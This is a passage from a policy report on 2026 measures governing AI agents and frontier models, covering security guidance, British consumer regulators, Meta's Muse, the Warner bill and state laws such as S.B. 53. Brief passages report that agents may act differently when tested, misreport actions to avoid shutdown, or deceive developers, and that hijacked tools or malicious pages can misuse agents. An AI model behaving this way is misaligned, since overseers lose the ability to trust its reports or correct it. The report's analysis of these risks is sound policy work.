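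Agent identity means each agent has its own cryptographic keys and is listed on a register of approved agents. The payment system rejects requests from any agent that isn't on the register. If the refund agent used a manager's login instead, the records would show the manager issuing every refund, and the shop couldn't block the agent without also locking out the manager. The agencies prefer keys that expire when a job is finished, because a thief can do less with them.

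Logging means recording what the agent did and what led to it. For each refund, the shop would keep the customer's message, the policy the agent looked up, the tools it used and the amount it paid. An agent may respond differently when given the same request again, so engineers can't rely on repeating a request to find out what went wrong. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to the logs.

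Logs have weaknesses too. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments under the agent's identity. The log looks normal because a trusted agent did make each payment. The agencies also concede that complete logs are very large and that useful signals are hard to find in them.

The last control is human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The agencies want the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, checking them all takes about 67 hours, which is more than eight people can do in a working day. If only 3 per cent of requests exceed £50, checking those takes two hours. Checking only those makes the agent worth having, but nobody looks at the other 97 per cent before the money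 is paid. The agencies leave such limits to each organisation, so two shops could both follow the advice and accept very different risks.

### The same refund under consumer law

Least privilege and the other security controls protect the shop better than they protect its customers, because an agent could stay within its permissions and still refuse refunds that customers are owed.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, addressed this problem in its guidance of 9 March 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The guidance gives its own example of a refund agent, which sometimes ignores the shop's extended returns policy. The CMA advises businesses to build customers' legal and contractual rights into an agent, have an experienced person review its conversations regularly, and correct mistakes quickly. Businesses should also tell customers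 that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions.

The most important principle in the guidance is that a business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop can't answer a customer's complaint by blaming the developer of the model. This is much simpler than the EU AI Act, which divides duties between developers and the companies that use their systems, though the shop and its supplier may still argue over which of them bears the cost.

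The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the CMA can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the consumer law that the guidance explains. The EU's maximum fine for a developer that breaks the main duties for frontier models is lower, at 3 per cent.

### Recognising another company's agent

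A shop can keep a register of its own agents, but its customers may start sending agents too. The shop's refund agent would then receive a claim made by software in a customer's name, and the shop would have to check whether the customer had authorised the software.

The US standards institute NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. It asked for information on agent security by 9 March, and for comments by 2 April on a concept paper about identifying agents and authorising their actions, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says the initiative also focuses on interoperability, or making agents from different companies work together.

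Neither document requires companies to do anything, but a voluntary standard could work well for agent identity. A shop that can't verify a customer's agent will probably turn it away, so developers have a commercial reason to agree on a verification method.

### Singapore and China

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Singapore's digital ministry calls it the world's first framework with a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). The framework recommends technical and organisational measures to reduce the risks of agents.

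The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. As in Britain, an organisation that buys an agent can't leave responsibility for it with the seller.

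In May 2026 China issued "implementation opinions on the standardized development of intelligent agents". *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Giardini, 2026) lists them among that month's main developments in AI regulation. Such opinions usually set a direction for officials and industry and leave penalties to later rules. They can still matter a good deal, because China has turned voluntary advice on AI into law before, as with labels for AI-generated content.

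### The British regulators and Meta's Muse

British regulators had to apply the principle of responsibility to a mass-market product in November 2026, when Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain. Muse can shop, book travel, send emails and chase refunds for its user. It had been downloaded more than 10 million times since its American launch in September, Reuters reported (Seers, in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*).

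On 16 November, eight days before the launch, the four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum wrote to ministers about personal agents. The four are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom. According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators expect companies to contact them early, meet existing legal requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements.

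The expectation about later changes is the most useful part, because an update can change which laws apply to an agent. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending and later starts recommending loans. Its provider might then need the FCA's authorisation. The letter creates no duty to reassess, but a company that doesn't reassess could end up breaking financial law.

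Meta made different concessions to different regulators:

- It changed its consumer terms after talks with the CMA. The Swedish news site Realtid reported that the terms were to require Meta to provide the service with reasonable care, and to warn users that Muse may give wrong answers or fail to do a task as intended (*Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*).
- It agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, which the regulator announced in the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026).
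- It launched the British version without access to bank balances, investments or mortgage information. Meta wants to add banking later, after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

Meta also described controls similar to those in the security agencies' advice. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that Muse needs the user's approval to buy anything or send an email, and that a separate "security agent" checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted.

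These descriptions come from Meta, and there was some reason for caution. In the week before the launch, Reuters reported that Muse had sent a Meta employee a message containing random bank balances. Most of the problems in that report seem to have come from a bug that Meta has since fixed. Realtid reported that the FCA had proposed testing Muse with Meta in the regulator's test environment before the launch, but that Meta declined. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said such tests usually take weeks or months to prepare, and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. A joint test might therefore have delayed the launch, but Meta had chosen the timetable.

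The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the regulator now had to examine "how Muse actually works in practice", according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The changes to Meta's terms hardly address that, because a fair contract doesn't prevent an agent from sending an email to the wrong person.

User approval also can't cover everyone whose information an agent processes. If Muse reads someone's inbox, it processes information about everyone who has written to them, including people who have never used the product and can't approve anything. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). Until then, companies have to work out for themselves how data protection law applies to such cases, with any advice the regulator gives them individually.

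In an earlier joint statement, the four regulators asked how businesses would disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). The question applies to Muse because Meta has signed agreements with retailers that make it easier for the agent to use their apps and websites, and users can't readily tell whether such an agreement affects which shop Muse suggests.

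### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a proposed American bill, would create a legal duty of loyalty. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents.

The draft would give people the right to use agents of their choice on large online platforms, those with at least 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Each platform would have to provide an interface for outside agents. An Amazon customer, for example, could have an independent agent manage her purchases. Phone companies have a similar duty to let customers keep their numbers when they move to a competitor, which makes it easier to leave.

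An agent acting for a user in this way would be a "custodial user agent". Its provider would have to register it with the FTC before it could represent anyone. The agent would then have to:

- protect the user's data
- keep real-time records of its actions and let the user see them
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user foreseeable harm, or going against the user's directions and reasonable expectations
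- obtain the user's express permission, which the user can withdraw, before delegating to another agent

These duties would also apply to a platform's own agent. If the customer chose Amazon's Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served her interests and not the company's. Independent bodies could certify that an agent complies, and a court would then presume that it did unless someone proved otherwise.

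Goodman doubts that providers can guarantee loyalty, because it isn't clear that even willing companies can fully control how their agents behave. She also points out that the EU has struggled to enforce a similar duty to open platforms against Apple and Meta. Access could also conflict with security. The cybersecurity agencies warn that each outside component gives attackers another way in, and this draft would require the largest platforms to admit many such components. Registration and limited permissions would reduce that danger, but a registered agent can still read a malicious web page.

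The duty of loyalty is owed only to the user. An agent that falsely told a shop that a parcel had never arrived, in order to get a refund, might be serving its user well. The shop would need to rely on fraud law and its own agent's checks.

### Which measures are binding?

| Measure | Date | Type | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | 22 January 2026 | Policy | Voluntary |
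| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | 17 February 2026 | Standards work | None |
| CMA guidance on agents | 9 March 2026 | Regulator's guidance | Not binding, but explains binding consumer law |
| Joint guidance from six security agencies | 1 May 2026 | Security guidance | Advisory |
| China's opinions on intelligent agents | May 2026 | Policy | Opinions usually carry no penalties of their own |
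| AI AGENT Act | 29 June 2026 | Discussion draft | None unless Congress passes it |
| British regulators' letter | 16 November 2026 | Letter to ministers | None of its own; existing laws apply |
| Meta's reporting scheme with the ICO | Announced 24 November 2026 | Company promise | Voluntary |

None of these measures is a statute in force. At an OECD forum on consumer policy in late 2026, officials from Europe, Indonesia and Argentina were still discussing whether to create new rules for harms from AI, and agents were one of their main concerns (Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Notebook From Paris* (2026)). This suggests that binding laws on agents were uncommon, though some country or US state may have had one.

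Existing law still applied to agents. The refund shop had to obey consumer and data protection law from the first day it used its agent, and the EU's AI Act covers most agents as AI systems. But the law mostly lacked specific duties to give an agent its own identity, limit its permissions or keep a record of each action.

### Dangers that permissions can't prevent

Frontier-model rules wouldn't have created those duties for the refund agent. It might run on a model far below every compute threshold, and its owner might be a shop with ten employees. The advice on permissions still applies, because the damage the agent can do depends largely on what the shop has connected it to.

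Limiting an agent's permissions does almost nothing about other dangers. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can do harm as a chatbot with no tools, just by answering questions. A criminal who has stolen a model's weights will ignore the joint guidance and can give an agent any access they like. Only measures aimed at the developer, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights, address these risks.

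The security agencies' guidance and the EU's code both address loss of control. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during tests or misreport their actions to avoid a shutdown, and they recommend checking regularly whether an agent can get round its safeguards. But they don't specify what result should stop an organisation from using the agent, whereas signatories of the EU's code must decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable.

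Permissions also work only as long as the software that enforces them does. In an August notice about an agent incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed the ability to exploit software flaws as one factor that makes unsafe actions more likely. How well a £50 limit in the payment system works depends on whether the model can break into that system. A small shop can't test this, so it relies on the model's developer to do so and to publish enough of the results, which California requires only of its largest frontier developers.

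## How much did the early steps shape later rules?

The promises and executive orders of 2023 and 2024 shaped the American state laws a good deal and the EU's rules somewhat less. California's S.B. 53 uses the compute threshold from President Biden's order and makes large developers publish the kind of safety framework they had promised at Seoul. New York and Illinois then copied California. Legislators kept most of the disclosure duties, but those in the United States dropped the powers to stop a dangerous model. The first measures for AI agents draw much more on cybersecurity practice and consumer law than on anything governments did about frontier models.

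### What counts as influence

Drafters rarely record which earlier texts they used, so a claim of influence needs supporting evidence. That evidence is strong if a later rule closely matches an earlier one in wording or structure and there is a documented link between them, such as a citation, a shared drafter or a legislator's statement. It is moderate if the match is loose or the link is indirect, and weak if the later rule merely resembles the earlier one.

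A later rule can resemble an earlier one without having been copied from it. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act later set the same deadline. New York's legislators may have copied the figure from S.B. 1047, or both states could have taken it from rules on data breaches and attacks against critical infrastructure, which CSIS points out sometimes use 72 hours too.

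Legislators' statements should also be treated with care, because a sponsor has good reason to present a new bill as familiar. They are most convincing when a change in the text supports them, as in New York. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Route Fifty reported that Governor Hochul then proposed rewriting the bill with exact wording from California's law. The final version uses California's test of $500 million in revenue, and Hochul said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework", according to Axios.

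### Four elements and where they came from

The table applies these grades to four elements of the later rules. Early use includes promises that governments negotiated with companies.

| Element | Early government use | Later statutes | Did the early use shape the statutes? | Measures for agents | Did frontier rules shape them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | EU AI Act; S.B. 53, then New York and Illinois | Strong evidence for the states, moderate for the EU | None uses one | No link |
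| Published safety framework | G7 code, October 2023, in general terms; Seoul, May 2024, in detail | S.B. 53, then New York and Illinois; EU AI Act, through its code of practice | Strong evidence for the states, moderate for the EU | None requires one | No link |
| Incident reporting | EU's draft AI Act, 2021, for high-risk systems; G7 code, October 2023, for advanced AI | EU AI Act; S.B. 53, then New York and Illinois | Moderate evidence for the EU draft, weak for the G7 code | Meta's voluntary scheme with Britain's data protection regulator | Weak evidence |
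| Outside testing | White House commitments, July 2023 | EU AI Act, as an option; S.B. 53, as a disclosure; Illinois, as a yearly audit | Moderate evidence | Optional certification in Senator Warner's draft bill | Weak evidence |

The compute threshold is the clearest textual link between the early steps and later rules. S.B. 53 covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and Biden's order used the same phrase. The number reached S.B. 53 through S.B. 1047, an earlier bill by the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists S.B. 1047 among the later bill's inspirations. CSIS says that the order's threshold also became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. The order may have encouraged them to use compute,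 but the 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues had already discussed such thresholds, and the negotiators settled on a figure ten times lower less than six weeks after Biden signed the order.

The sponsors of both state laws have traced their safety framework rules to companies' voluntary commitments. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's lower house, said it largely sought to replicate what companies had promised to the Biden administration and at the Seoul summit, according to the IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. A press release in the *What They Are Saying* series of endorsements from Senator Scott Wiener's office states that S.B. 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The Seoul text was not the only source, since Wiener had introduced S.B. 1047, which required a written safety plan, three months before the summit. The bill and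 the summit probably both drew on frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023.

Incident-reporting rules drew less on the promises. The EU's 2021 draft already required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, and California's experts took their approach from aviation and medicine. The California law's requirement to report a model that dangerously deceives its developer seems to have no precedent, and Wiener's office calls it a world first.

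Outside testing has had the least stable history. New York's legislators included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act and then dropped it. CSIS recounts that California's added one to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois made audits mandatory a year later. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that the Illinois bill followed the New York and California laws, but neither of those laws requires an audit, so that requirement must have come from somewhere else, possibly the abandoned drafts. Virginia and Connecticut had also recently passed laws on independent verification organisations, an idea that the draft federal Great American AI Act borrows.

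The measures for agents have different origins from the frontier rules. Limited permissions, separate identities and activity logs were standard in computer security long before ChatGPT, and the rule that a British business is responsible for its agent's actions comes from consumer law. Meta's reporting scheme and Warner's certification plan resemble parts of the frontier rules, but no public statement or shared drafter links them to those rules.

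### What legislators dropped

Licensing was the first early proposal to be dropped. Sam Altman had asked for it in May 2023, but by 2024 OpenAI was opposing S.B. 1047, which would have required much less.

The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all leave out the mandatory shutdown proposed in S.B. 1047. According to CSIS, even the strictest members of the European Parliament had not considered such a power when they negotiated the AI Act. The AI Kill Switch Act revived the idea in Congress in July 2026.

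The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk came close to becoming law in California and New York. S.B. 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, and Hochul negotiated the ban out of the RAISE Act. In Europe, the promise partly survived in the code of practice, and the Commission can restrict a model that breaks the rules.

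CSIS illustrates the loss with Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos. It argues that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that a different developer might have sold the product. The export controls of June 2026 did force Anthropic to restrict its newest models, but officials never had to show that the models posed an intolerable risk, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet. The episode therefore supports CSIS's case for a legal test, even though it shows that the government could force a developer to restrict its models.

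### Why disclosure survived

Companies were already disclosing much of what S.B. 53 requires. In a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A duty to stop would have been new for all of them and could have cost a company the revenue from its best product.

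Disclosure rules also spare legislators from deciding which models are too dangerous to allow, a decision they were badly placed to make. To ban such models, a state has to define "too dangerous", find people who can measure it, and defend the result in court. If officials are wrong, they may block a useful product or approve a harmful one, and they get the blame either way. A state that asks a company to describe its own precautions avoids most of these problems, because the company sets the limit.

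The politics favoured disclosure too. Each bill needed a governor's signature, and Newsom had shown in 2024 that he would veto a bill he thought too strict. When Wiener tried again, legislators gave up a good deal to reduce opposition. The committee's list of changes to S.B. 53 includes these:

- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
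- They removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- They made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential instead of public.
- They narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Because of the last change, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

Three business groups, including the state chamber of commerce, opposed even the weaker bill. They called a $1 million fine for a possible "paperwork error" excessive and asked for 60 days to correct violations. Disclosure was the part that a majority could defend, because companies had difficulty arguing that they couldn't do what most of them had promised to do.

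Disclosure may also become less useful. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six cases of AI oversight, from criminal sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. He argues that disclosure works well when the only problem is that a company is keeping a simple system secret. It works less well with recent models that can detect a test and change their behaviour, since a company may then honestly publish wrong results. Rost rated all six cases himself and offers his findings only as hypotheses. But the concern about tests doesn't depend on his ratings, and it applies to every law that relies on a developer's own evaluations.

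### Three explanations of the convergence

CSIS finds four elements in all nine of the frameworks it compares: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. This agreement is narrower than it sounds, because six of the nine are American state bills, several of which copy one another, and a seventh is a proposal by Anthropic. The agreement that needs explaining is mostly between the EU, the American states and the companies.

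One explanation is that the EU exported its rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this. It can happen because companies follow EU rules everywhere or because other governments copy them. The AI Act was the first of these laws, and the California committee names it as an inspiration for S.B. 53. In New York, Gounardes and Bores (2025) answered critics who had called their bill unworkable by pointing out that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had just agreed to follow the EU's code.

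But the two sponsors said this in August 2025, two months after their bill had passed, so the code's list of signatories can't have shaped that version. The details of S.B. 53 also suggest little influence from the EU. It uses the same compute threshold as Biden's executive order, and it covers fewer risks than the EU's rules. Wiener's office stresses that California makes companies publish their safety plans, whereas under the AI Act they disclose them privately to a government agency. In that respect the California law is closer to the Seoul commitments than to the EU's rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) did praise the AI Act for letting officials consider factors other than compute, but California's legislators kept that decision for themselves.

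The second explanation is that governments wrote down what companies were already doing. Anthropic's letter supports this, and CSIS cites a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that found much agreement between companies' published frameworks and the EU's code. It also explains what American legislators dropped, because no company had a working procedure for letting the state switch off its models.

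Existing industry practice accounts less well for what the later laws added, since it did not include fines, reporting deadlines or Illinois's audits. Companies also did not develop their practices entirely by themselves. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted several of them to publish their first frameworks, so part of what counted as industry practice by the time California legislated was the result of an earlier government request.

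CSIS prefers a third explanation, which it calls coevolution. It argues that the frameworks developed side by side between late 2023 and 2025 because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 in California and, shortly after the veto, began chairing the group that wrote the EU code's section on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the code's transparency group and co-wrote the California report. Lawmakers in different states coordinated their bills. Many of the same campaign groups, some with the same philanthropic funders, took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same handful of companies lobbied everywhere.

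These examples establish a route between Brussels and Sacramento, which the other two explanations mostly lack. But they don't show how much the shared experts changed. Several kinds of evidence would count against the theory:

- **One-way copying.** If one government simply took another's text, it needed no shared experts. This is largely what happened among the American states. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that S.B. 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws, and New York's rewriting confirms it.
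- **The same rules without the same people.** South Korea also chose 10^26 operations. If its drafters had no contact with this circle, the number spread because anyone could read it in Biden's order.
- **Experts who lost.** Bengio backed a bill that Newsom vetoed, and he has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". California still made outside evaluation optional. The experts seem to have had more influence over which ideas legislators discussed than over which ones they adopted.

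The most plausible account combines all three. A small group of experts carried the ideas between jurisdictions, company practice largely determined which of those ideas could pass in the United States, and other states then copied California. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like S.B. 53 after Newsom signed it. Companies had reason to encourage this. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's change because it gave companies working in several states clearer expectations.

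If CSIS is right about the overlap, the agreement among the nine groups is also weaker evidence that the rules are good than it would be if each group had reached the same answer separately. A few dozen people could have carried the same mistake to several places. CSIS also notes that people from poorer countries had almost no part in the process.

### Did promises prepare the way for law or delay it?

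Supporters of voluntary steps can point to how quickly the Seoul promises became law. Newsom signed S.B. 53 only 16 months after the summit, and the state senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0. Legislators could draw on the promises for vocabulary and for a list of precautions that companies had called feasible. They could also object when companies seemed to fall short, and Bores told the IAPP that New York needed a law because "we saw behavior that didn't add up to those commitments". Companies that kept their word also had a reason to want a law. Anthropic warned that, without one, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

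Governments could arguably have written these rules without the companies' promises. EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for frontier models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, and Wiener introduced his first bill before the summit too. A promise also didn't guarantee that a company would accept the same duty in law. IBM and Meta both promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but the AI Alliance, which includes both companies, told New York's legislators that the RAISE Act would create "layers of busy work".

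Critics' best evidence that the voluntary approach delayed binding rules comes from Britain, where the AI minister treats such rules as a fallback in case voluntary testing fails. In the United States, the voluntary White House commitments of July 2023 were meant to last only until regulation replaced them, but more than three years later Congress still had not passed any.

The American half of this argument is weaker, because Congress often fails to regulate technology even when companies have made no promises. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that supported the RAISE Act, compared AI to social media, on which he said policymakers had passed no significant legislation. The companies' promises also did not stop the EU from choosing binding rules over the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy wanted.

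Critics also charge that the promises let companies set the terms of the law. Bores admitted as much about his own bill, saying, "We're holding them to even less than what they promised". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final version required still less, after pressure from the technology industry. Under S.B. 53, the main standard a company must meet is the one it writes for itself. A defender could answer that companies would have lobbied just as hard without the promises, and that negotiations over the law would have started from weaker terms. That is probably true of the duty to publish a framework, but it doesn't explain why a promise to stop, which 20 companies had made in public, was so easy to leave out.

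Illinois offers some evidence that these terms are not permanent. Just over nine months after Newsom signed S.B. 53, Governor Pritzker approved a law, passed almost unanimously by both houses, that added yearly audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer cannot easily avoid a requirement in one of them.

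A federal law based on S.B. 53 could end that process. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily amend its law, while Congress may take years to change one even when most members want to. The group therefore wants any federal version to let an agency adjust which developers are covered and what they must report. California's legislators had considered giving their attorney general a similar power over the law's scope, but dropped it, among other concessions, to get the bill passed.
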